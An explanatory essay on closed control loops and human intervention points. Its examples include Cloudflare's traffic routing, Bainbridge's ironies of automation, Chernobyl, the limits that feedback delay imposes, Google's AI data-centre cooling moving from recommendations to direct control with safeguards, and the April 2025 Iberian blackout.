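# Closed control loops at planetary scale and the loss of points where people can intervene

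## How a closed control loop works and where people can step in

In a closed control loop, a system senses its own state, computes a response, acts, and then senses the result. The cycle needs no outside input to continue. Such loops now run much of the infrastructure people depend on, including power grids, stock exchanges, cloud computing platforms and satellite fleets. They are usually faster and steadier than manual control, but they also remove moments when a person could have noticed and stopped a mistake.

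An intervention point is a moment when a person has the information, time, authority and means to change what the system does before the effect is irreversible. Some intervention points exist by accident, for instance because a machine is slow. Others are human checkpoints, which designers build in so that the system waits for a person or gives one a chance to veto. Conditions may get worse while the system waits. Whether a checkpoint is worth that risk depends largely on how fast the system changes and on what the person at the checkpoint can see and do.

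### From a thermostat to a global network

In a room thermostat, a sensor reads the temperature, a controller compares the reading with the temperature the occupant chose, and a switch turns the heater on or off. The room warms or cools, the sensor takes a new reading, and the cycle repeats. Sensing, computation and actuation (acting on the system) make up the basic feedback loop in FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the online companion to a textbook by Karl Åström and Richard Murray. A heater on a timer is an open loop because it runs for the same hours whatever the temperature of the room. The thermostat corrects for the weather, an open window or an ageing boiler even if nobody planned for them. According to FBSwiki, feedback can also make a system unstable, feed sensor errors into its behaviour, and tie parts together so that each depends on the others.

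The same cycle can span continents. As of 2023, the internet company Cloudflare ran data centres in 300 cities to handle traffic between websites and their visitors. Tuber, Orden and Grilo, in *How Cloudflare’s systems dynamically route traffic across the globe*, describe how the company replaced a manual procedure with a closed loop. Previously, when a data centre lost machines or a connection, visitors' requests began to fail and an alert paged the network engineers. Customers suffered these errors until the engineers diagnosed the problem and withdrew some of the data centre's routes, the announcements that draw internet traffic to it, so that the traffic went elsewhere. The engineers put the routes back once the data centre recovered.

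A program called Traffic Manager now does this work. It measures processor use in each data centre and moves traffic away when usage passes the level at which performance begins to suffer. Suppose a site runs at 90% of its processor capacity, the target is 85%, and requests take up 18,000 milliseconds of processor time per second. The load at the target would be 18,000 × 85/90, or 17,000, so the program moves requests that use 1,000 milliseconds per second to the nearest sites with room, starting with customers on the free plan. Then it measures again, and brings the traffic back when the site has capacity.

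People still choose the goal. Cloudflare decided that a certain measure of processing time should stay under 20 milliseconds. An algorithm uses past data to work out the processor load at which each site would miss that goal, and that load becomes the site's maximum. To check a single move of traffic, an engineer would have to assess a threshold computed by software, in a network with 12,500 connections to other networks. Tuber and colleagues write that people can no longer easily predict where traffic will go in a network of that size. Without a forecast, a move that relieves one data centre could overload another, so the company built a second program that withdraws a test route from a site and records where the replies arrive instead. For Christchurch in New Zealand, it predicted that 99.8% of the traffic would shift to Auckland.

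"Planetary scale" can mean global reach, which Cloudflare's network has, or action on the planet itself, such as a deliberate change to the climate. Sherman's 2024 book chapter, *Planetary Platform Automation*, makes a related distinction between the "global", which concerns human societies and their territories, and the "planetary", which also includes geology, biology and chemistry. Sherman observes that the instruments people use to monitor and model the Earth increasingly coordinate action without human intervention, and welcomes this. The chapter's ideal is "operations without operators", and one of its examples is a mechanism in which carbon output would set prices automatically. This is a philosophical proposal, and Sherman does not examine how people would stop such a mechanism if it went wrong. That question is harder for action on the planet than for global reach, because a change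 to the atmosphere could not be reversed as easily as Cloudflare can send traffic back to a data centre.

### The four conditions for stepping in

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that putting a human "in the loop" of an AI system does not ensure control. They say reviewers also need usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, and both the authority and the ability to change what happens. Without these, approval becomes largely a formality. The same conditions apply to a power station. A person can be present and attentive and still lack one of them.

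When automation works well, it can hide the information people need to step in. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and aircraft, noted that a controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a boiler slowly loses power, the thermostat runs it for longer, and the room stays at 20 degrees until the boiler can no longer keep up. Until then, an occupant watching the thermometer sees nothing wrong. People may also have too little time to step in. In a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, Bainbridge's example of a very fast process, some failures develop within a few seconds, before an operator could work out what was happening. People may also lack authority by design. Some operators have only the job of watching the automation and calling a supervisor if it goes wrong, so they may spot a fault early but have no permission to touch the controls.

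In the 1986 accident at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, the operators lost the means to intervene effectively. The control engineer Stein (2003) reconstructed the accident in a published lecture, warning that the interpretation was very simplified. At low power the reactor was unstable, because more steam in its tubes strengthened the reaction, which made more steam. The operators had let the power fall far below the permitted minimum. They had also withdrawn all but six to eight control rods, although the rules required thirty, and had switched off circuits that would have shut the reactor down automatically. When the power began to climb, the controller drove in all three available banks of rods at full speed, but Stein judged this too little and too slow. Stein estimated from the recorded traces that the power grew at a rate of 1.5 to 2 per second, so it doubled in less than half a second.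 The people in the control room had enough practical control to disable the safety circuits, but by the last seconds no action left to them was strong and fast enough. Stein argues that the circuits they had switched off earlier in the night would have saved the plant by shutting the reactor down automatically.

Engineers and policymakers often distinguish between a person in the loop, who approves each action; a person on the loop, who watches and can override; and a person out of the loop, who learns of the action afterwards. Cloudflare's engineers were in the loop when they rerouted traffic by hand. Traffic Manager now lets them sleep through the night, as Tuber and colleagues put it, so they are out of the loop for many individual traffic moves, although they still set the goal.

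None of these positions guarantees the four conditions. Someone in the loop who must approve hundreds of requests may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue, and then has authority without information. Someone on the loop may have excellent information but too little time. Requiring approval for each action also slows the loop, because it adds the person's reading and thinking time to every correction, even those that needed no scrutiny. An observer with a veto slows the loop only when they use it.

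### Why delay matters

Delay is the time between a change in the system's state and the moment a correction takes effect. It includes the time to measure, transmit, compute and act, plus any time a person spends reading and deciding. Stein illustrated why delay matters by balancing sticks. A long stick falls slowly enough for the hand to follow. A shorter one is harder to balance, and nobody can balance a very short one because it falls faster than a person can see and react.

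The simplest mathematical version starts with a disturbance x that grows in proportion to its own size:

dx/dt = ax

Here a is the growth rate, and the disturbance doubles every 0.69/a seconds. Now add a correction that is proportional to the disturbance, with strength k. If the correction acted at once, any k larger than a would make the disturbance die away. If it arrives τ seconds late, it responds to the disturbance as it was τ seconds ago:

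dx/dt = ax(t) − kx(t − τ)

A correction with k smaller than a never catches up with the growth. A very strong correction overshoots because it keeps pushing for τ seconds after the disturbance has gone. This drives the system in the opposite direction and causes swings that get larger each time.

A rough calculation shows how the room between too weak and too strong closes. If x changes slowly, the old reading x(t − τ) is about x − τ dx/dt. With this in place of the old reading, the equation becomes

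(1 − kτ) dx/dt = −(k − a)x

A correction of strength k therefore shrinks the disturbance only if k is larger than a and smaller than 1/τ. When aτ reaches 1, no value of k meets both conditions.

This approximation is crude for strong corrections, but the exact analysis puts the limit in the same place. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, show that no proportional correction, whatever its strength, stabilises the system once aτ reaches 1. For a given strength, the longest tolerable delay is

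arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²)

This is close to 1/a when k is barely larger than a, and it falls towards zero as k increases. The doubling time is 0.69/a, so the upper limit of 1/a is about 1.44 doubling times. The table applies the formula to a disturbance that doubles every 10 seconds and to one that doubles every 10 minutes.

| Strength of the correction (k divided by a) | Longest delay if the disturbance doubles every 10 seconds | Longest delay if it doubles every 10 minutes |
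|---|---|---|
| Barely above 1 | 14.4 seconds | 14.4 minutes |
| 2 | 8.7 seconds | 8.7 minutes |
| 5 | 4.0 seconds | 4.0 minutes |
| 10 | 2.1 seconds | 2.1 minutes |

Suppose a person needs 30 seconds to read and approve a proposed correction. If the disturbance doubles every 10 seconds, it grows eightfold before the approval comes, and the delay is about twice the longest at which a correction of any strength could contain it. If it doubles every 10 minutes, it grows by less than 4%, and even a correction ten times stronger than the growth would still work with more than a minute and a half of additional delay. For a 30-second delay, the dividing line is a doubling time of about 21 seconds. When disturbances grow faster than that, as in the Iberian blackout of April 2025, requiring approval for each correction can defeat its purpose.

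In real systems, growth rates and delays change over time, and several disturbances interact. Corrections also have a maximum size and speed, which the equation ignores. Stein stressed that a system with an unstable component recovers only from disturbances below a certain size, because the strongest available correction can't counter a larger one. Practical designs therefore need far more margin than the equation's limit implies.

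The X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings, had an instability that grew at a rate of up to 6 per second, comparable to that of a one-foot stick being balanced upright. Stein did not think a pilot could manage that unaided for very long. The aircraft's structure and computers allowed reliable control up to about 40 radians per second, less than seven times the growth rate, whereas Stein recommends a factor of at least ten. The X-29 needed an exemption from the usual stability specifications before it could fly. Automatic control then kept it stable through a test programme of 374 flights, which it completed without incident.

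The simple limit can also be too strict. It applies to a correction that keeps responding in proportion to an out-of-date reading, but a person who shuts a system down has to act only once, before the damage is irreversible. Suppose a disturbance doubles every 10 seconds and does no harm until it has grown a hundredfold. The person then has about 66 seconds, so a 30-second decision is quick enough. If the harm begins at four times the original size, the person has 20 seconds and will be too late. Prediction is another way around the limit. Kunisch and Rodrigues designed a controller that estimates the present state, forecasts the state at the moment the next correction will take effect, and responds to that forecast. The method depends on a good model and a known delay, and an error in the estimate of an unstable state grows along with the disturbance.

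Designers can thus have a machine make the fast corrections and leave slower choices to people, such as choosing the target and setting in advance the operating limits that the controller may not cross. They usually also expect people to take over when the automation fails.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge argued that this remaining duty is the hardest one in the plant and that automation makes it harder. Designers who see operators as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks that the designers could not automate and with watching a machine that rarely goes wrong. As the machine becomes more reliable, the operator gets less practice.

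Operators who only monitor a plant gradually lose their manual skill. Experienced process operators bring a plant to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing around the target. An expert who has spent years monitoring may therefore control the plant like a novice and set it oscillating. A plant that needs a manual takeover probably has something wrong with it, so the operator needs more skill than usual. Operators' knowledge of the process fades too, because they learn how it behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire.

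Operators also need to know what the plant is doing right now. Manual operators used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator called to the controls by an alarm has no such preparation and must act quickly on very little information. Constant watching does not solve this problem. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Alarms can take over the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Managers sometimes require operators to keep a written log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

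Engineers install the computer because it handles more variables, more quickly, than a person can, so the operator cannot verify in real time that it is following its rules and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Skill is not one of the four conditions for an intervention point, but it affects how long a person needs and how well they can interpret the information they have. For example, a 30-second approval step works only if the reviewer can still recognize a bad correction.

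Bainbridge's paper draws on earlier studies and reports no new experiment, and some of those studies complicate its argument. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but that an autopilot gave better results in a complex cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal. The pilots planned more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because they no longer had to fly it as well. So automation can either dull a person's attention or free them to think, depending on the task and the workload.

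Bainbridge proposed remedies that require spending or reduce efficiency. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on simulators, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. The automation should fail obviously rather than degrade gradually, so that people notice. The most successful systems, which almost never need a person to intervene, may need the most spending on training. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge called for a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment, instead of relying on the operator. If engineers cannot achieve that and the consequences of a failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

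## Google's data-centre cooling, from advice to direct control

Data centres use pumps, chillers and cooling towers to remove the heat from their servers. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind introduced a system that recommended settings for this equipment to the operators. Two years later, a new version applied its settings without waiting for approval. Google made this change because the operators found it too much work to check the recommendations and apply them by hand, even though temperatures in a data centre usually change slowly enough for a person to check each correction. Google replaced the operators' approval with operating limits, automatic checks and a fallback to the older controls.

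### Why Google removed the approval step

The best settings for a cooling plant depend on the weather, on the load and on each other. For example, if the cooling towers work harder and produce colder water, the chillers (large refrigeration machines) need less power. Evans and Gao (2016) describe in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* how they trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to find better combinations of settings. One group of networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two other groups predicted the temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the system could check whether a recommendation would break an operating limit.

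Operators then decided whether to follow the recommendations and changed the settings themselves. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned useful practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment. But they also said that carrying out the advice "required too much operator effort and supervision", and they asked for similar savings without the manual work. In *Google Enlists Artificial Intelligence to Save Energy* (Ranger, 2018), one operator, Dan Fuenffinger, says that automation allowed finer and more frequent adjustments with fewer mistakes.

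The direct-control system makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day. If an operator needed two minutes to check and enter each one, the work for a single site would take almost ten hours a day. Most of the decisions would be routine, so approval fatigue would also be a risk.

Managers also had two years of experience with the system's advice before it could act alone. Joe Kava, Google's vice president for data centres, said in an MIT Technology Review article, *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), that managers trusted the earlier system and had few concerns about giving an AI more control. The published accounts do not include how many recommendations operators rejected or why. That information would be the most direct evidence of what operators had been catching when they reviewed the recommendations.

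### One five-minute cycle

Every five minutes, the 2018 system took a snapshot of the cooling plant from thousands of sensors and sent it to software in Google's cloud. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The software discarded combinations that would break a safety constraint or whose effects it could not predict with confidence, then chose the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. The data centre's own control system checked these settings against a second set of constraints before applying them, and the next snapshot recorded the result.

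Gamble and Gao do not give the formulas. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar algorithm that DeepMind and Google later tried in other buildings. In reinforcement learning, software learns from the results of its actions which ones earn the most reward, and here the reward was low energy use. The team trained ten neural networks on the same data from different random starting points and treated disagreement among them as uncertainty. If a quantity must not exceed a limit u, a candidate setting passes only when

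μ + ασ ≤ u

Here μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation, and α sets the degree of caution. The team used α = 1.

If the chilled water must stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C), a setting with a predicted peak of 44.2°F and a standard deviation of 0.5°F passes, because the sum is 44.7°F. A setting with a predicted peak of 44.5°F and a standard deviation of 0.9°F fails at 45.4°F, although its average prediction is within the limit. The algorithm normally applies the same penalty for uncertainty when it compares energy use, so an unfamiliar setting needs a larger predicted saving to be chosen.

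### What replaced approval

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards but say little about the failure each one guards against, so the second column of the table is partly inferred from how the safeguards work.

| Safeguard | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Discarding actions with uncertain effects | A poor prediction in unfamiliar conditions |
| Checking actions in the cloud and again on site | An unsafe choice by the AI, or a mistake in one of the checks |
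| Continuous monitoring of the safety constraints | An action that looked safe but pushes the plant past a limit |
| Automatic switch to a neutral state after a violation | A violation to which nobody responds in time |
| Smooth transfer during the switch | Sudden changes to the equipment |
| Constant communication between cloud and site | A lost connection that leaves the site with outdated instructions |
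| On-site rules as a backup | Loss of the AI controller |
| Human override at any time | A problem that the automatic checks miss |

These safeguards moved the operators from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where a manager could watch the system work, see its confidence in a proposed change and intervene. Operators also kept control of the operating limits. Google allowed the AI a narrower range of settings than it might have used, giving up some savings for reliability, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

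Uncertainty estimates can fail because networks can agree with each other and all be wrong. Luo and colleagues found that their model often predicted energy use from the state of the plant alone, without using the proposed settings. Its predictions still looked accurate because the old controller had rarely varied many of those settings in the training data. The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected. If ten networks had shared this flaw, their agreement could have produced a high confidence estimate for a useless prediction.

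Limits on a controller's actions can work even when it makes decisions too often for anyone to approve each one. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a separate Google project that tested a controller for the fans and water valves on a server floor. The controller made a new decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day. The researchers kept each control within a range that past data suggested was safe, and capped the change at each step because large changes may wear out the hardware. The controller planned a sequence of actions but carried out only the first, then planned again from new readings, so it could correct for a forecast error after one step.

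### The savings and their baselines

| System | Baseline | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Google's 2016 recommendations | The same data centre with recommendations switched off | 40% less energy for cooling |
| Google's 2018 direct control | Performance before AI control | 12% improvement at launch, about 30% after nine months |
| Lazic and colleagues' server-floor controller | Existing local controllers | Potential saving of about 9% of floor cooling costs |
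| Luo and colleagues, university campus | Tuned rule-based controller | 9% less energy |
| Luo and colleagues, mixed-use building | Tuned rule-based controller | 13% less energy |

The 40% and 30% reductions are not directly comparable, so they don't show that direct control saved less than advice. The 2016 figure came from tests at one live data centre, while the 2018 figure covered several and measured the energy needed for each unit of cooling. The 2018 system also had a narrower range of settings. Google did not publish a comparison between advice and direct control at the same sites, so the energy saved by removing approval is unknown. Later accounts have obscured the differences between the figures. Data Centre Magazine (2026), for example, presents the 40% reduction as a result for Google's global fleet.

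The energy expert Jonathan Koomey told MIT Technology Review that cooling took about 10% of a data centre's energy. At that share, a 30% cut in cooling energy would reduce the total by about 3%. That saving is worth a lot of money to a company of Google's size, but even a small added risk of a serious cooling failure could outweigh it, because such a failure could damage servers or interrupt services.

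### Trials in commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues provide a better test of the energy savings. Working with the building-management company Trane, they had an AI control the chillers of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic, for three months each. The AI and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days, so both faced similar weather and demand. The researchers excluded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Trane's rules had been tuned before the trials, so the savings might have been larger against an ordinary plant. The AI saved most in cool weather and at low loads, because there is little to optimise when equipment runs near full capacity.

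The trials also showed how hard it is to replace a person's judgement with written limits. The researchers and building managers agreed on 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on the resulting conditions, such as water temperature. The software could guarantee that it met the first set, but meeting the second depended on the accuracy of its predictions. Managers could easily say whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they found it much harder to list every unacceptable situation in advance, which they had not needed to do when they approved each action.

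Some of the limits were too strict. At times they conflicted and left the AI with no permitted action, so the plant went back to Trane's rules. In other cases, they barred the AI from settings that the rule-based controller was using. The team noticed these errors and relaxed the limits. A missing limit is more dangerous because the AI keeps running normally, and people may learn of the gap only when something goes wrong.

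An operator had to flip a switch before the AI could control a plant. Control returned automatically to the rule-based controller if the AI broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action. DeepMind's team and Trane, the building-management provider, could each turn the AI off if a recommendation made them uncomfortable, and Trane then had to switch it back on by hand. No one had to approve individual actions while the AI was running.

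The researchers also did not let the learned model make some slow decisions. A chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours, but the model predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the researchers used hand-written rules to set how many chillers ran. The order in which the chillers ran could change only every few weeks, and the researchers left it out of the AI's control altogether.

### Cooling control in 2025 and 2026

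Since Google introduced its system in 2018, other companies have also used learned controllers in their data centres. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites Zhan and colleagues, who in 2025 reported energy savings of 14–21% in a production data centre. Their controller learned from stored operating data, which avoids risky experiments on a live plant. Evidence of such savings is still uneven, and a survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), finds that researchers rarely connect a prediction's accuracy to the energy it saves.

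Researchers are also working on the testing problem. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator, so their controller had to learn from the plant itself, at about 300 readings a day. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) uses digital twins, simulations of a particular facility, to make AI control more reliable. *LC-Opt* (2025) offers a benchmark in which reinforcement learning and AI agents control simulated liquid cooling.

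Many new AI data centres use liquid cooling, which can leak, and a leak needs a faster response than a five-minute cycle allows. The data centre may have to stop computing jobs, isolate machines, cut power and close valves. NVIDIA (2026) describes software that carries out such responses automatically, under policies that operators configure beforehand. The response depends on where the leak is and how many devices it affects, with templates that range from a single device to a whole building. Operators therefore make their main decision, how much to shut down for a given alarm, before any leak occurs. If they set the threshold too low, a few faulty sensors could shut down a room full of working machines.

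### Why this loop could do without approval

Google's cooling system could run without approval partly because there was time to correct mistakes. Luo and colleagues note that cooling demand in a Google data centre is fairly stable, unlike demand in a commercial building, which changes as people come and go. Lazic and colleagues found that temperatures along the server racks respond more slowly than the air leaving the cooling units. An operator who notices a poor setting therefore has a realistic chance to override it before the servers overheat. This slow response would also have left time for a 30-second approval step, so Google gave up a checkpoint that required a lot of labour but whose delay was tolerable.

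The most important limits concern quantities that sensors measure directly, such as temperature and pressure, so software can check them continuously. These checks work only if the sensors are accurate, and in the commercial buildings some drifted out of calibration. At one point a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor. The AI learned to compensate by setting the chiller 2°F higher, which saved energy while the main sensor's reading stayed within its limit. If the main sensor had been the faulty one, the same behaviour could have made the water too warm without triggering an alarm.

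Finally, the plants had a fallback that did not depend on operators' manual skills, which can fade with disuse. The on-site rules could run the cooling alone, less efficiently but well enough. In the commercial trials they did so every other day, which tested the fallback regularly. Gamble and Gao do not report how often Google's data centres used their fallback. If a fallback seldom runs, engineers may not notice that it no longer suits the equipment.

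They also give no figures for how often operators intervened, the automatic switch to the neutral state occurred, or the AI broke a constraint. A low number of interventions would be hard to interpret by itself, since it could mean that the system made few mistakes or that operators had stopped looking for them. It is also unclear whether the system experimented on live data centres. In the commercial buildings, the AI used 5% of its decisions to try promising settings with uncertain effects, though only ones it predicted would stay within the constraints.

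The system's present state is also uncertain. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives an average PUE of 1.09 across the company's data centres in 2025, which means 9 units of overhead energy for every 100 that the computers use. The page does not mention AI control of cooling. The closest thing to a published safety record is the work of Luo and colleagues. In one of their trials, the AI met the constraints on water temperature and other conditions about as often as Trane's rules did, and both sometimes broke them.

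## The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, about 90 seconds after voltages in Spain began to climb. Unlike Google's cooling system, the Spanish grid relied on operators to connect equipment that could have held the voltage down. The equipment was available, but they ran out of time to connect it by hand. This delay was only one of several causes, and some of the most damaging actions came from automatic devices that disconnected power plants too early.

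ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate the blackout. In ENTSO-E's briefing on the results, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first in which excessive voltage drove the collapse.

### How a grid divides control by time

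Europe's grid carries alternating current at a frequency of 50 cycles a second. The frequency shows whether generation matches consumption. If a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls across the whole connected continent. Voltage, roughly the electrical pressure in a line, can be too high in one region and normal in another.

Voltage depends heavily on reactive power. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains reactive power through coils and capacitors, which store energy and return it twice in every cycle without doing useful work. By convention, coils absorb reactive power, which lowers voltage, and capacitors produce it, which raises voltage. Sending a lot of reactive power over a long distance requires a large voltage difference between the two ends, so equipment in northern Spain can do little about high voltage in the south.

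A transmission line produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage, which stays fairly constant, and absorbs it in proportion to the square of its current. If the current halves, absorption falls to a quarter and production hardly changes, so lightly loaded lines raise the voltage.

Grid controls act at different speeds. Within seconds, generators automatically adjust their output to the frequency, and voltage regulators in conventional power stations adjust how much reactive power the stations absorb or produce. Protection relays disconnect equipment in a fraction of a second if a reading passes a set limit. Other automatic controls work over minutes, such as tap changers, which alter a transformer's ratio to correct the voltage on one side of it. They typically wait 10 to 60 seconds before the first step, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident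 investigation* (2026), because reacting to every brief change would wear them out. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid EPRI, an American research institute, for the review.

Operators handle what the faster layers of control do not, by connecting lines, changing exports and ordering power stations to start. The software that warns them of risks usually runs every 5 to 15 minutes, so they depend on those faster layers to keep the grid stable while they decide what to do.

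On 28 April, Spain had little fast voltage control. Wind and solar supplied about 70% of its generation, mostly from the south-west, but Spanish rules did not require these plants to regulate voltage. That left ten conventional power stations to do so, few of them in the south-west. Another unit, in Andalusia, had become unavailable the evening before. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, ran security assessments in the morning and concluded that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). EPRI found that the number of large generators available for voltage control was the lowest recorded that year.

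### The oscillations and their remedy

At 12:03, voltage and power flows across the peninsula began to swing 0.63 times a second, and kept swinging for about five minutes. Bialek attributes the swings to the controls of a renewable power plant. At 12:19 a slower oscillation began, at about 0.2 swings a second, and lasted about three minutes. In this oscillation, generators in Iberia moved against those in eastern Europe, a pattern engineers knew well.

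Spanish and French operators followed a protocol agreed in advance. They reconnected transmission lines, reduced Spain's exports, and set a direct-current link with France to carry a fixed amount of power. The oscillations stopped. But the reconnected lines took over part of the other lines' load, and lower exports reduced the power crossing the country. Many lines therefore carried less current and absorbed less reactive power, which raised voltages.

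The way Red Eléctrica cut exports added to the effect. The company explains in *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) that it accepted the most competitive offers to reduce output. These came mainly from solar plants in the south, which absorb less reactive power when they generate less.

During the oscillations, the voltage in parts of the 400 kV (kilovolt) network dropped to about 375 kV. Operators responded by disconnecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. This was a sensible correction for low voltage, but it left less equipment in service to deal with high voltage. From 12:22, as voltages recovered, operators began reconnecting the reactors. They also ordered a gas-fired power station in Andalusia to start, but it would need an hour and a half to do so.

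EPRI asks why operators did not call on hydroelectric plants, which start much faster. Many large hydro units had shut down that morning in response to market prices, and the public reports EPRI reviewed do not explain why they stayed off.

### The last 84 seconds

By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and voltages had settled below 420 kV. Voltages then began to rise at many points at once. Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW (megawatts), and smaller wind and solar units lost another 208 MW. Demand on the local networks appeared to grow by 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar panels disconnected and homes drew power from the grid instead. The table uses the panel's timeline, as reported in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

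| Time | Event | Seconds until collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to rise | 84 |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off 355 MW | 27 |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip, with a loss of 727 MW | 8 |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several regions begin to trip, with a loss of 928 MW | 7 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding starts | 5 |
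| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | 3 |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the grid collapses | 0 |

When each plant tripped, it stopped both absorbing reactive power and sending current through the lines. Each change raised the voltage and pushed other plants towards their own disconnection limits. This is also a closed loop, but it amplifies disturbances.

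The exact order of events remains uncertain. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) quotes the panel's explanation that some plant owners had no recordings of the faults and that not all the data had accurately synchronized timestamps. The panel could not find a cause for many of the trips.

The blackout cut off all the load on the two mainland grids, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, according to Digital Substation. Portugal's grid was fully restored at 00:22 the next morning, after about 12 hours, and Spain's transmission system at about 04:00, after almost 16. Several attempts to restart Spanish regions on their own failed, so those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours. During the recovery, people had hours rather than seconds to act, and Red Eléctrica's staff controlled the grid manually through more than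 7,000 remote switching operations.

### The reactors that operators could not connect in time

At 12:32, about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors was in service. ENTSO-E's panel found that reconnecting reactors had helped stabilise the voltage until then, but that operators could not connect the rest in time. Someone had to choose a reactor and then process the switching. If this took 30 seconds, an operator who started when the Granada transformer tripped would have finished at 12:33:27, three seconds after the collapse.

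Operators had more time before 12:32 but less reason to act, because the voltage was within Spanish limits and had been too low a few minutes earlier. According to pv magazine, the panel also found that operators could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the system required and what generators were supplying. Small solar installations were largely invisible to them.

But there had been broader warnings. On 22 April, voltages in the south-west had risen by around 20 kV in less than two minutes and passed 435 kV. On the morning of the blackout, large swings had already disconnected some customers. EPRI argues that operators elsewhere would typically have begun to operate more cautiously at that point, for example by starting hydro plants.

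Red Eléctrica's operators may also have doubted their authority to override the market's order of merit, which ranks plants by price. In recordings of calls between control rooms, which Endesa supplied and EPRI reviewed, they mentioned a shortage of voltage-controlling plants in the south and described the order of merit as an obstacle to getting more. The recordings do not show whether they believed they could override it.

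EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. Operators switched one southern reactor six times in three hours, and in one ten-minute period they disconnected 17 reactors and connected five lines. At that pace, the grid had already changed by the time the risk software finished its next calculation, so operators were acting before they could learn the results of their previous actions.

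The panel recommends that grid operators control shunt reactors automatically. About half of France's reactors can already connect themselves when the voltage rises quickly. EPRI describes a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022 during which 35 reactive-power devices switched automatically in quick succession and helped to prevent a collapse. Automatic switching would have made it safer for Spanish operators to disconnect reactors during the oscillations, because they would not have had to reconnect each one themselves.

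It is less clear whether automatic reactors alone would have prevented the blackout. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have stopped the cascade, but generators can supply that reserve as well as reactors. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), a study of such cascades, found fast reactive-power actions that prevented further trips in simulations of four standard test grids, wherever its method classified them as feasible. Reactors also work in steps, so a badly designed scheme could overshoot or keep switching back and forth. On 28 April, any scheme would have had to handle oscillations that moved the voltage by up to 30 kV. EPRI therefore stresses the size and placement of the devices, and the panel also calls for more equipment that can adjust continuously.

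### Generators, protection settings and voltage limits

Operators would have needed fewer reactors if the conventional power stations had met their reactive power requirements. The panel found that several large generators reached the required level less than 75% of the time. Spanish rules required plants to reach it in only 75% of the five-minute samples taken each hour, and imposed no financial penalty for failing to do so. A plant could therefore fall short for 15 minutes in every hour and still comply. The final rise in voltage lasted less than a minute and a half, so even full compliance would not have guaranteed help during it.

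Renewable plants made the voltage less stable because they operated at a fixed power factor, which ties reactive power to output. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant generating 100 MW absorbs about 20 megavars of reactive power, and if its output drops to 50 MW, it absorbs about 10, whether the grid's voltage is high or low. The inverters that connect wind and solar plants to the grid can control voltage, but Spain's rules did not require them to. Portugal required voltage control from its larger renewable plants and had no voltage problem until the disturbance spread from Spain. Red Eléctrica had proposed a similar rule and was still waiting for approval. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) treats this delay as a lesson about slow governance.

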